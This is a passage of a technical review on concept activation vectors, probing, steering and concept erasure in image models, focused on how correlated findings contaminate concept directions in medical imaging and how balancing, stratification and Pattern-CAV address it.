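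### What carries over to medical images

The false-positive test needs only concept labels, so a hospital could run it on radiographs. A researcher would collect images that the oedema probe flags but that show no oedema, check what else they show, and train the second probe on them. If most of them show effusions, the researcher has also identified effusion as the contaminating finding.

Report-based labels would spoil the test unless someone rechecked the images. If 5% of the radiographs labelled negative actually show oedema, and the probe flags 81% of true cases and 19% of the others, then 18% of its apparent false positives are real cases, and the second probe's data would include the concept.

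Background replacement suits concepts with an outline and a separable background. It could test whether a probe for a mole's pigment network relies on the surrounding skin or on a ruler beside the mole. It could not separate the network from irregular pigmentation, because both lie inside the same mole. Oedema spreads through the lungs and has no clear outline to cut along. Cutting out an enlarged heart would destroy the finding, because radiologists judge the heart's size against the width of the chest. The segmentation score also cannot separate two findings in the same place.

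These percentages do not transfer to medical images. Photographs of horses and sinks have entirely different settings, whereas two chest radiographs show the same anatomy in much the same position. A medical probe therefore has less background to rely on, but disease can make two findings more strongly correlated than horses and pastures are.

### When layers disagree

A TCAV score is calculated at one layer of a model, and another layer can give the opposite result. In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" seemed to favour the class "solid red squares" in one layer and count against it in the next, although probes detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, "striped" had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer but no clear effect in earlier layers, although the probes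 for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested.

Significant TCAV results for the same concept and class mostly agreed in direction across layers. On a score where higher values mean better agreement, the mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes. However, the score was below 0.5 for 158 of 690 combinations of concept and class in Elements and for 13 of 96 in ImageNet.

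Nicolson and colleagues trace the disagreement to the nonlinear steps between layers. For example, if a step sets negative values to zero, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the next layer's input from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves that input at 0. No fixed change in the later layer therefore has the same effect as the earlier change for every image. They prove that an exact match is possible only if the function between the layers is linear, or linear with a repeating pattern added. Even the best-matching later direction they found by optimisation left an error. Ordinary concept directions matched less well than the optimised ones, but better than random ones.

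The chain rule shows what this does to a TCAV score. Let $f$ be the function from an earlier layer to a later one, and let $J(a)$ be the matrix of its derivatives at the representation $a$. For a direction $u$ in the earlier layer,

$$\nabla h_{1,k}(a) \cdot u = \nabla h_{2,k}\big(f(a)\big) \cdot J(a)\,u$$

where $h_{1,k}$ and $h_{2,k}$ compute the logit for class $k$ from the earlier and the later layer. Testing $u$ in the earlier layer is the same as testing $J(a)\,u$ in the later one, and that vector changes from image to image. The direction that a researcher fits in the later layer is a different vector, so the two scores answer different questions. It may also contain a different amount of a correlated concept, because the strengths and the noise in the two-concept model vary between layers.

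High probe accuracy doesn't show which layer to use. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested a "dog" direction against all 1,000 of their network's classes. In the layer they used, a small step along the direction raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. In several other late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out. The researchers attribute this to poor alignment rather than to the concept being harder to read there.

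*GCAV* (2025) reports that in one layer of another image network, GoogLeNet, every concept tested had a high score for "zebra". It proposes a method that makes scores much steadier across layers. However, a direction that contains the same correlated concept in every layer also gives steady scores. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists inconsistency between adjacent layers as a separate problem from the tendency of scores to absorb the contribution of correlated concepts.

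The way agreement is measured matters as well. *E-TCAV* (2026) averages the following quantity over all concepts:

$$1 - \left|\mathrm{TCAV}_{\text{layer 1}} - \mathrm{TCAV}_{\text{layer 2}}\right|$$

Scores of 0.45 and 0.55 then have an agreement of 0.90 even though they are on opposite sides of neutral, while scores of 0.6 and 1.0, which are both positive, have an agreement of only 0.60. A researcher who wants to know whether a finding raises or lowers the output needs the direction of each score as well as the difference between them.

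### The melanoma re-analysis

Nicolson and colleagues based their medical test case on a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, which used concept directions from a single layer of a skin cancer model. Yan's data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar setup by training a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 images, reaching a validation AUC of 0.91. Their concepts were 12 clinical features that experts had labelled in derm7pt and three image artefacts that they labelled by hand (rulers, dark corners left by a round aperture, and dark borders). They used 70 example images and 30 directions for each concept.

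The probes for artefacts were 80–90% accurate. Those for clinical features were only 50–65% accurate with random negatives and 60–75% with "absent" negatives. Random negatives make the task harder because some of them show the feature. If 30% do, even a perfect probe would be only 85% accurate on a balanced set. That is still far above 65%, so most of the weakness must have another cause, such as subtle features, noisy labels or a model that does not encode the features linearly.

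The TCAV scores nevertheless looked good. Atypical and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many features scored consistently across layers. The artefacts often had no significant effect. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that these results, taken alone, give some evidence that the model works as human experts do.

They nevertheless reject both sets of clinical scores. With random negatives, the probes detect the features too poorly for the probes' directions to represent those features. With "absent" negatives, the probes are more accurate, but features with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, often have the most similar directions.

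A small calculation shows how shared negatives can produce such a similarity. Let the presence of any vessels move the representation by a vector $m$, and let irregularity move it by a further $t$ and regularity by $-t$, at right angles to $m$. With "absent" images as negatives, the differences of means are

$$d_{\text{irregular}} = m + t, \qquad d_{\text{regular}} = m - t$$

If $m$ is twice as long as $t$, the two concept directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the negatives are instead random images, a third with irregular vessels, a third with regular vessels and a third with none, their average is $\tfrac{2}{3}m$. The directions then become $\tfrac{1}{3}m + t$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}m - t$, and their similarity falls to −0.38. The network and the positive examples are the same in both cases.

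The similarity of opposites is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. It can arise in a network that represents vessels perfectly, and the similarity of 0.11 for vascular structures is small, equivalent to an angle of 84°. It does show that such a direction contains "vessels of any kind" as well as "irregular vessels", so a high TCAV score for that direction cannot establish that the model relies on the irregularity.

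The TCAV scores also give reason for doubt, because they looked much the same with either set of negatives, although one set of probes was barely better than guessing. If a direction can lose most of its connection with a feature and keep its TCAV score, something other than that feature may be producing the score.

In this dataset, the probes could be detecting melanoma instead, because the irregular features are warning signs and images that show them include more melanomas. Suppose half of the lesions with irregular streaks are melanomas, compared with a fifth of those without. Suppose also that a probe ignores streaks and uses only the model's melanoma prediction, which is correct for 83% of melanomas and 83% of other lesions, about what an AUC of 0.91 allows. The probe would flag 50% of the images with irregular streaks and 30% of those without, so its accuracy for streaks on a balanced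 set would be 60%. That is within the range for random negatives and at the bottom of the range for "absent" negatives.

Whichever layer the probe is fitted in, a step along its direction raises the melanoma output for almost every image, so the TCAV score is always close to 1, consistent with textbook descriptions of melanoma. Probes for irregular vessels or an atypical network could have much the same direction and equally convincing scores. Whether this happened in Nicolson and colleagues' model is unknown, but testing the probes only on harmless moles would remove melanoma as a cue. Rejecting the probes does not settle whether the model uses the clinical features.

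Choosing the negatives, the images without the concept, is a general difficulty. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls this choice "rather arbitrary" and notes that TCAV scores may depend strongly on it. It also shows that, for a network trained on small everyday photographs, someone can push the scores towards 0 or 1 by manipulating the concept direction. A paper that reports TCAV scores without describing the negatives leaves out part of the concept's definition.

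The probes for the three artefacts were accurate, but the direction for dark borders was still skewed. Nicolson and colleagues computed how much of each direction's length fell on each cell of the activation grid. The direction for dark corners was strongest in the corners in the earlier layers, as it should be. The direction for dark borders was strong only at the top, probably because the example images had more dark borders there. Randomly flipping the example images raised the probes' accuracy for all three artefacts and made more of their TCAV scores significant, but the border direction remained lopsided.

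Even then the results were inconclusive. A ruler appeared to raise the melanoma output in one layer and lower it in another, and the two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no basis for preferring either layer. If the model hardly responds to rulers, more examples may not help, because the instability that Schnoor and colleagues describe for responses near zero would remain. The scores for dark corners suggested some influence on the diagnosis but varied widely between repeats. Planting an artefact in the ISIC images would at least provide a known answer to compare with.

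Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed earlier papers that used concept directions, including some on skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue slides. Almost none had checked whether entanglement, location or the choice of layer affected the results, and the few exceptions had only fitted directions in several layers.

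## Does a concept that can be read drive the diagnosis?

A probe reads a representation without changing it, so its score cannot show whether the diagnosis would have been different without the finding. For example, if 512 activations feed the logits in a network's last layer, the logit for one diagnosis is a weighted sum $w_k \cdot a$. Changing $a$ along any of the 511 independent directions perpendicular to $w_k$ leaves that logit unchanged. If the network represents a finding along one of these directions, a probe may read the finding perfectly even though it has no effect on the logit for that diagnosis.

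### Unused information in language models

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can read a concept from a language network even when that concept could not help with the network's training task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then froze the networks and trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one network design, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many ordinary sentence pairs and 50% for guessing.

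Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for the same design, trained on the full data, fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similarly, if a hospital freezes a foundation encoder and adds a pneumothorax classifier, the encoder may represent pacemakers or the patient's sex because of its earlier training, whether or not the classifier uses them.

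To measure use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased a property from a model's representations and checked whether the model got worse at its task. The model was BERT, which predicts words in a sentence. Their erasing method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the property and then removes the probe's direction $v$ from every representation:

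$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

It repeats both steps until a new linear probe does about as well as always guessing the most common label. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property erased | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine categories) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
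| Part of speech (coarse categories) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but erasing this information did not make word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

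### Adding a concept direction

Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a concept. A researcher adds a multiple of the concept direction to the representation and runs the rest of the network. TCAV measures the effect of an infinitely small step in the same direction. If the direction represented only the intended finding, a rise in the output would show that the later layers respond to that finding. It would not show how much the finding matters in ordinary images, because a long step can produce a representation unlike that of any real image.

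A step along a contaminated direction adds both concepts. In the two-concept model, the logit depends only on the second concept. A step along the difference of means that adds all of the first concept also adds 0.6 of the second, which equals the correlation, and raises the logit by 2.4. A step along the least-squares direction that adds the same amount of the first concept also adds 0.17 of the second and raises the logit by 0.67. Either result would wrongly suggest that the model uses the first concept.

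In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) applied steering to a model that drafts radiology reports and answers questions about X-rays. They work for Harrison.ai, which developed the model. They fitted directions for 17 chest findings and 24 bone and joint findings, mainly using the difference of means, and scored them on held-out data. The mean AUC was 0.873 for the chest and 0.895 for bones and joints. Chest AUCs ranged from 0.776 for pleural effusion to 0.999 for scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine). They appear to have chosen the layer for each finding by its score on the same held-out data, which would make the AUCs somewhat too high.

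The directions were far from independent. The mean absolute cosine similarity was 0.335 for the chest findings and 0.305 for the others, whereas random directions in a large space would average close to zero. The similarity was 0.77 between atelectasis and consolidation, and 0.75 between breathing tubes and central venous catheters. The directions for fracture and spondylosis (wear of the spine) were nearly opposite, at −0.76. Mall and colleagues conclude that the model groups findings as a radiologist would. But correlated labels would produce the same pattern, particularly when the directions are computed as differences of means. Patients who need a breathing tube usually have a catheter too. Patients with a fresh fracture tend to be younger than those with a worn spine, so the fracture direction could partly represent age.

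In the steering test, Mall and colleagues took images without a given finding, added or subtracted the finding's direction at every position in the input, and recorded the change in the logit for the first token of the finding's name. The table gives some of the chest results. At a strength of 1, the vector added or subtracted is as long as the average representation.

| Finding | Probe AUC | Logit change, strength −1 | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
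|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.853 | −2.72 | +3.12 | +3.49 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | 0.843 | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.797 | −3.65 | −0.60 | −2.64 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.776 | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 |
| Atelectasis | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |

Subtracting the direction lowered the logit for all 41 findings. Adding it raised the logit at both strengths for 8 of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 others. Mall and colleagues call these 19 findings bidirectional and conclude that the model actively uses them. They consider the other 22 directions dependable for detecting and suppressing a finding, but not for inducing one.

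That is too generous to most of the 22, because for 21 of them, adding the direction lowered the logit at both strengths, just as subtracting it did. Adding the effusion direction made the word "effusion" less likely than subtracting it did. Damage to the representation is a simpler explanation than suppression, because the steps are very large. A step as long as the representation and at right angles to it turns the representation by 45°. Mall and colleagues also measured suppression only on images that lacked the finding, so they didn't test whether subtracting a direction removes a finding that is present.

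The choice of output adds further uncertainty. "Joint effusion", "joint replacement" and "joint space narrowing" begin with the same word, so the test presumably tracked the same logit for all three. A single logit is also hard to interpret, because a word's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others. If a step lowered every logit by 5, no probability would change.

How well a probe could read a concept did not reliably predict the steering results. Among the chest findings, those that could be steered in both directions had a mean probe AUC of 0.93, and the rest had a mean of 0.82. Among the bone and joint findings, the means were 0.87 for those that could be steered in both directions and 0.92 for the rest. The probe for a loose body in a joint had an AUC of 0.999, but adding its direction lowered the logit by 3.75.

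The bidirectional findings are more convincing, because general damage would not raise the logit in one direction and lower it in the other. But contamination could have this effect. If the oedema direction also adds an enlarged heart, the enlarged heart may make the model more likely to write "oedema". Checking this requires knowing how each step changed the logits for the other findings, which Mall and colleagues do not report. They also do not compare their directions with random ones.

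Some researchers make the steering direction orthogonal to the directions for correlated findings. This changes how the direction is fitted, but they still have to measure how steering along it affects other findings.

### Erasing a concept

Erasing a finding's direction tests whether the model needs that finding. If the direction represented only that finding and the diagnosis changed after erasure, the later layers must have been using it. If the diagnosis stayed the same, the model might not use the finding, or it might hold the same information elsewhere.

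When findings are correlated, erasing one removes part of the other. The next table shows the effect of erasing the first concept in the two-concept model, where the diagnosis ignores that concept. The last row uses LEACE, a newer method that changes the representations only as much as needed to stop a linear probe from predicting the label.

| What the researcher removes | Effect of first concept on the logit | Effect of second concept on the logit |
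|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 |
| The correct direction | 0 | 4 |
| The least-squares direction | −0.46 | 2.75 |
| The difference of means | −0.36 | 0.59 |
| LEACE | −0.92 | 1.53 |

Removing the difference of means takes away 85% of the second concept's effect. The diagnosis would get much worse, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the first concept. The first concept originally had no effect on the logit, but each of the three contaminated erasures makes it lower the logit. LEACE works as designed here. The second concept predicts the label for the first, so a method that removes everything predictive of that label has to remove some of the second concept too.

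Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that INLP can mix features in this way from its first step, and that later steps cannot undo the mixing. In their example, a classifier predicts people's professions without using gender, but its predictions depend on gender after INLP tries to erase it. With enough steps, INLP can destroy all the information in the representation. In their experiments on text, INLP removed more of the main task's features as the correlation increased, until the classifier was no more accurate than chance. When the original classifier did not use the concept, erasure either made it use the concept or made it less accurate, regardless of the correlation.

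These results weaken amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy as evidence of use. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem with a second control, in which they gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained its later layers. This restored accuracy for most properties, but for grammatical relations between words it recovered only to 73.8%, from 94.1% originally, so they concluded that the erasure had removed unrelated features too. *Amnesic Probing* also had a problem with precision. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, removing random directions affected the main task more than INLP did. This did not happen with the two replacements it tested, LEACE and mean projection.

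A random-direction control rules out general damage but not contamination. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied text-only medical language models. Steering did not correct their errors, but erasing the direction with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and this damage was specific to that direction. The paper presents this as evidence against a purely correlational explanation. The result does show that something along the direction matters to the task. In the two-concept model, however, erasing a contaminated direction also does far more damage than erasing a random direction in a large space would, even though the named concept plays no part in the diagnosis.

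Current work outside medicine directly measures how erasing one concept damages others. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose a method that trains a nonlinear probe for the target concept, then changes each representation to make the probe fail. The method moves each representation only in directions in which similar real representations vary. They tested it on celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, erasing one attribute at a time. After each erasure, they trained a new probe to see how much of the target remained. They also compared the accuracy of probes for other attributes trained before and after the edit.

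The evaluation is useful here because it was done separately for the five attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated. When the target was "male", for example, the most correlated attribute was "wearing lipstick", with an absolute correlation of about 0.80. Each method's score was the number of targets for which it could keep the average loss of accuracy on the five other attributes within a limit.

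| Method | Limit on average loss | Targets within the limit, most correlated attributes | Targets within the limit, least correlated attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCE++ (strongest version) | 1 point | 19 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| MANCE++ (strongest version) | 3 points | 34 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Obliviator (earlier method) | 1 point | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Obliviator (earlier method) | 3 points | 15 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

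A study that checked only unrelated attributes would have reported almost no damage from MANCE++. The exact counts are less certain than they look, because there were only 300 test images and Avitan and colleagues used those same images to choose the best step of each erasure. An average loss of one point means 15 more errors in 1,500 decisions.

Erasing one concept can also reduce a probe's accuracy on a correlated concept without damaging the model's representation of it. In the two-concept model, the least-squares probe for the first concept has an AUC of 0.87 because it also uses the second concept. If a researcher erased the second concept perfectly, a new probe for the first would have an AUC of 0.76, even though the first concept's axis was untouched. To distinguish damage from the loss of a correlated cue, the researcher would have to score the control probes on images in which the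 erased finding is held constant. A hospital could adapt the test by erasing effusion and then scoring oedema and rib fractures separately, testing the oedema probe only on patients without effusion.

### Altering the image

The third intervention edits the image itself. If the edit changed only the finding, any resulting change in the diagnosis would show that the model uses the finding. This tests the whole model, including the layers before the probed one. An edit made by hand needs no concept direction, so it avoids errors in fitting one. But it is hard to change a finding in a medical image without changing anything else.

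The crudest edit replaces the whole image. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked the medical model MedGemma yes-or-no questions about 3,199 chest radiographs, then swapped each radiograph for one from another examination, usually of the same patient. The answer changed in 4.3% of trials when the prompt included the original radiology report and in 20.9% when it did not. The encoder that turns the image into numbers does not receive the report, so a probe on that encoder would give the same score in both conditions. How much a model uses a readable finding can therefore depend on what else is in the prompt. The swap changes every finding at once, so it cannot show which one altered an answer.

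Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used concept directions to make a more specific change. They used 250 chest radiographs with a finding and 250 without to fit a direction in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Adding the direction to an image's compressed representation exaggerates the finding in the reconstruction, and subtracting it reduces the finding. When the finding is an enlarged heart, the heart in the reconstructed image visibly grows or shrinks.

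Maksudov and colleagues scored the edits by comparing the region that changed with boxes drawn around the finding. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Concept directions averaged over several batches from the NIH collection of chest radiographs scored 0.363 for an enlarged heart, 0.050 for effusion, 0.039 for atelectasis and 0.0004 for nodules. An earlier method, which follows a classifier's gradient instead of a concept direction, scored 0.286, 0.143, 0.096 and 0.009 on the same findings. The concept directions did better only for the heart, which is large and always in about the same place. Maksudov and colleagues attribute the poor results for small findings to blurry reconstructions and to the varying positions of those findings in the lung.

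These images can also be contaminated. The negative examples were studies without the label, so the direction for an enlarged heart may also add fluid or a pacemaker. The directions for atelectasis from two hospital collections had a cosine similarity of 0.41, which Maksudov and colleagues take as a sign that the directions generalise. But the directions would also be similar if atelectasis accompanied the same other findings in both places. Images have the advantage that a radiologist can check them for unwanted changes, and could label every finding without knowing which one the direction was meant to change. The study tests what the directions depict, but it does not test what a diagnosis depends on, because Maksudov and colleagues did not pass their altered images to a diagnostic model.

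Researchers can also test a model by erasing a finding from the image instead of from the model's representation. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares such edits with matched control edits. One model variant it tested reported a pneumothorax in 25 of 48 radiographs that showed one, in 21 of 48 after the pneumothorax was erased, and in 12 of 48 healthy radiographs. Most of the positive answers therefore did not depend on what the edit removed. The higher count in edited than in healthy radiographs could come from chest drains, traces of the pneumothorax that the edit missed, or marks left by the editing.

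### From a concept ranking to an edited image

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, use concept directions to decide which edits to try. A separate vision-language model scores how well each image matches each of thousands of words. For each word, a penalised regression finds the direction in the audited model's representation that best predicts those scores. The method then takes a tiny step along that direction for every image, averages the resulting change in the audited model's output, and ranks the words by that average.

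They first tested the method by training OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images, on drawings of simple shapes. One feature always accompanied the label "positive" and a second mostly accompanied "negative". They reversed the second association in the auditing images, which gave the two features a correlation of 0.6. The ranking still gave the second feature a negative score in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates features with outputs. Contamination from the first feature would have pushed that score upwards, so in most runs it was too weak to reverse the sign. A faint clinical finding would be more vulnerable to contamination than these plain colours and shapes. In a separate test, the method failed for features defined by their position in the image.

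On photographs of skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) were among the words that most raised the model's output for "malignant". The images that best matched these words showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, not tattoos or purpura. A researcher who relied on the words without checking the images would have reported that the model uses purpura.

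Janizek and colleagues then drew four purple dots on computer-generated pictures of clear skin. As expected from the ranking, the dots raised the output for "malignant" on darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because the two versions of each picture differed only in the dots. Adding brown dots as a control would make it stronger still, since a dark spot on clear skin can look like a mole.

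Janizek and colleagues also applied the ranking to 400 CheXpert radiographs, half of them normal, and asked the model to tell normal from abnormal. One of the words that most raised the output for "abnormal" was "wiring". The images that best matched it showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. They call this an obvious shortcut, which is plausible, but they did not edit any radiographs to check. Patients with wires on their chests are usually ill, so the "wiring" direction may partly represent the illness. A step along it would then raise the output for "abnormal" even if the model ignored the wires. Drawing leads onto normal radiographs, or erasing them from abnormal ones, would show whether the wires themselves affect the output.

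## Can better examples or constrained directions separate the concepts?

TCAV, steering and erasure all start from a concept direction, so an error in the direction affects all three. Some researchers try to prevent this error by choosing examples so that the correlated finding is equally common in images with and without the target concept. Others keep the images they have and constrain the directions.

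### Balancing the second concept

In the two-concept model, the second concept enters the difference of means only because it is more common among the positive examples than among the negative ones. If it appears in a share $q_+$ of the positives and a share $q_-$ of the negatives, the direction is

$$d = \big(s_1,\; (q_+ - q_-)\,s_2\big)$$

In the original example, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 gave $(1, 2.4)$. Any two equal shares make the second entry zero, so the direction is correct. A least-squares probe fitted to examples balanced this way also gives the second axis no weight, because the two labels are no longer correlated.

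Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) balanced their examples in this way in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*. They trained a ResNet-152 to label endoscopy images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal, then tested whether it relied on polyps (growths on the lining) or on instruments in view. For each concept, they drew 20 pairs of example sets, each pair made up of 45 positive and 45 negative images. In each set for the polyp concept, 20 images showed an instrument, and in each set for the instrument concept, 20 showed a polyp.

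They call the resulting directions relative. Kim and colleagues had used that term differently, for a direction learned by contrasting images of one concept with images of another. If the positive images show only the first concept and the negative images only the second, the two-concept model gives $(1, -4)$. That direction can help tell the two findings apart, but it mostly represents the absence of the second.

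With the balanced sets, the TCAV score for polyps was 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class in all 20 repeats. Instruments had no significant effect on either class. The balancing makes it unlikely that instruments explain the polyp score, but it controls for nothing else. The network's abnormal class also included inflammation and haemorrhoids, and a direction for "anything abnormal" would produce the same scores. Ruling that out would require some negative examples that show other abnormalities.

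Heat maps from another method cast doubt on the seemingly reassuring result for instruments. They suggested that the network treated instruments as evidence for "normal", although an instrument is no sign of health or disease. Storås and colleagues therefore cut the endoscope's insertion tube out of some images and pasted it into others. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal images. The network could have learned this association in training, because the normal class included views in which the endoscope bends back on itself and its tube is visible.

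A pasted tube may also cover the abnormality, which would push the output towards "normal" as well. Pasting a patch of healthy lining with the same shape would show how much of the drop comes from covering. If the tube itself matters, TCAV missed a real effect. Storås and colleagues suggest that its estimate of the concept direction may be skewed. The concept may also be too broad. They found that instruments marked with the number 20 counted towards "abnormal", so a single direction for all instruments could combine opposite effects, which balancing the polyps cannot correct.

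### The price in discordant cases

Half of the 90 images in each of these pairs of sets are discordant, with 25 showing one concept alone and 20 showing the other alone. Endoscopy has public collections devoted to instruments, which makes such images easier to find. In the imaginary chest X-ray collection with 90 images of both findings, 10 of each alone and 890 of neither, only 1% of images show oedema without an effusion. A researcher would have to search about 2,500 images to find 25 that do.

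The simplest way to balance an existing collection is to discard images until the four groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps every image but gives each group the same total weight, so an image from a small group counts for more. If group $g$ has $n_g$ images, the reweighted difference of means is about as precise as one from a balanced set of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{16}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

images, assuming equal noise in every group.

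| Group sizes (both, first only, second only, neither) | Images left after discarding | Effective number after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 100, 100, 400 | 400 | 640 |
| 90, 10, 10, 890 | 40 | 75 |

Reweighting the second collection gives its 20 discordant images half of the total weight. A wrong label among them therefore does much more damage than one elsewhere, and wrong labels are especially common in discordant cases.

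Matching goes further by pairing each positive image with a negative one that shares several characteristics, such as the second finding, age and type of scanner. It fails when an image has no such match. *ICON decomposition* describes an attempt to draw test sets from 16,661 brain scans so that a given characteristic was unrelated to age while the spread of ages stayed the same. This worked for six of eight characteristics. It was impossible for employment status, one of the other two, because the youngest age groups included no retired people.

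### Reporting results within strata

A researcher who cannot balance the training examples can still score the probe more carefully. Stratified evaluation divides the test images by the second concept and compares only positives and negatives from the same stratum. If stratum $s$ has $n_s^+$ positives and $n_s^-$ negatives, the combined score is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{strat}} = \frac{\sum_s n_s^+\, n_s^-\, \mathrm{AUC}_s}{\sum_s n_s^+\, n_s^-}$$

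In the chest X-ray example, the ordinary AUC for oedema compares 100 positives with 900 negatives, or 90,000 pairs. In 80,100 of them, one image shows both findings and the other shows neither, so an effusion detector ranks them correctly. The two images have the same effusion status in only 9,800 pairs. The effusion detector ranks those at random, so its stratified AUC is 0.5, compared with an ordinary AUC of 0.94.

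A good stratified AUC shows that the probe carries information about the first concept beyond the second, but not that it ignores the second. In the two-concept model, the least-squares probe responds mostly to the second concept, yet its stratified AUC is 0.72, close to the correct direction's 0.76. Among images that match on the first concept, the probe detects the second with an AUC of 0.94, whereas the correct direction scores 0.50. Papers should report this reverse comparison alongside the stratified AUC.

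Kale and Bajwa similarly rescored their pneumothorax probe on patients without a chest drain, and 92 positive cases were enough to show a large drop in performance. The chest X-ray example has only ten cases of oedema without effusion, so chance can move a useless probe's AUC almost 0.2 above or below 0.5. Keeping that AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 would require about 130 such cases, or about 13,000 images drawn at random from the same population.

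### What balancing cannot fix

Most findings co-occur with several others. CheXpert labels twelve disease findings, so matching images with and without one finding on every combination of the other eleven would create 2,048 groups in each set, many of them empty. A researcher can instead match how often each of the other findings appears in the two sets, which leaves eleven conditions to satisfy at once. The definitions of the findings limit some of these matches. Every image that shows consolidation should also show lung opacity, so opacity can be equally common with and without consolidation only if every image without consolidation shows opacity too.

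Balancing one finding can also unbalance another. An effusion without oedema often has a different cause, such as pneumonia. Suppose half of the patients with an effusion but no oedema have pneumonia, compared with a tenth of everyone else. In the original collection, pneumonia appears in 10.0% of the oedema cases and 10.4% of the other images. After the researcher makes the four groups equal in size, it appears in 10% of the oedema cases and 30% of the other images. The oedema direction no longer contains effusion, but it now points partly away from pneumonia. The researcher will not notice this if the collection has no pneumonia labels.

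The type of probe also matters, even when the examples are perfectly balanced. The earlier example of a max-margin classifier had one image of each kind, at $(1, 1)$, $(3, -1)$, $(-3, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Max-margin and least-squares probes trained on these images both weight the two axes equally, because the second concept moves the representation by $(-2, 2)$, which lowers the first activation, and the weight on the second axis cancels this. The probe's score then doesn't depend on the second concept, but a step along the probe's direction adds both concepts equally. The difference of means for the same images is $(4, 0)$, which is exactly how the first concept moves the representation.

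### Pattern-CAV

The second family of remedies changes how the direction is computed. Pahde and colleagues use their pattern, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference of means, as the concept direction and call it a Pattern-CAV. For $N$ images with representations $a_j$ and labels $t_j$, it is

$$h = \frac{1}{N\sigma_t^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (a_j - \bar{a})(t_j - \bar{t})$$

where bars denote averages and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. Each entry shows how much one activation changes with the label.

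One advantage of a Pattern-CAV is that it still follows the concept's direction when the scale of an activation changes. Multiplying a single activation by 1,000 makes the concept move that activation 1,000 times as far, and the corresponding entry of the Pattern-CAV grows by the same factor. A logistic regression without a penalty shrinks the corresponding weight by a factor of 1,000, because the smaller weight now has the same effect on the prediction as the original weight did. Its direction therefore moves away from the concept's true direction unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

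Pahde and colleagues tested this method on concepts whose true directions they could measure. They added timestamps to skin images, brightened hand X-rays, and changed body parts on computer-generated birds from the FunnyBirds dataset. They then calculated the true direction by subtracting each unaltered image's representation from that of its altered copy. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 (an image network), the Pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than a classifier's weights were. The classifier was better at telling the two groups of images apart, so Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights when the task is only to detect a concept.

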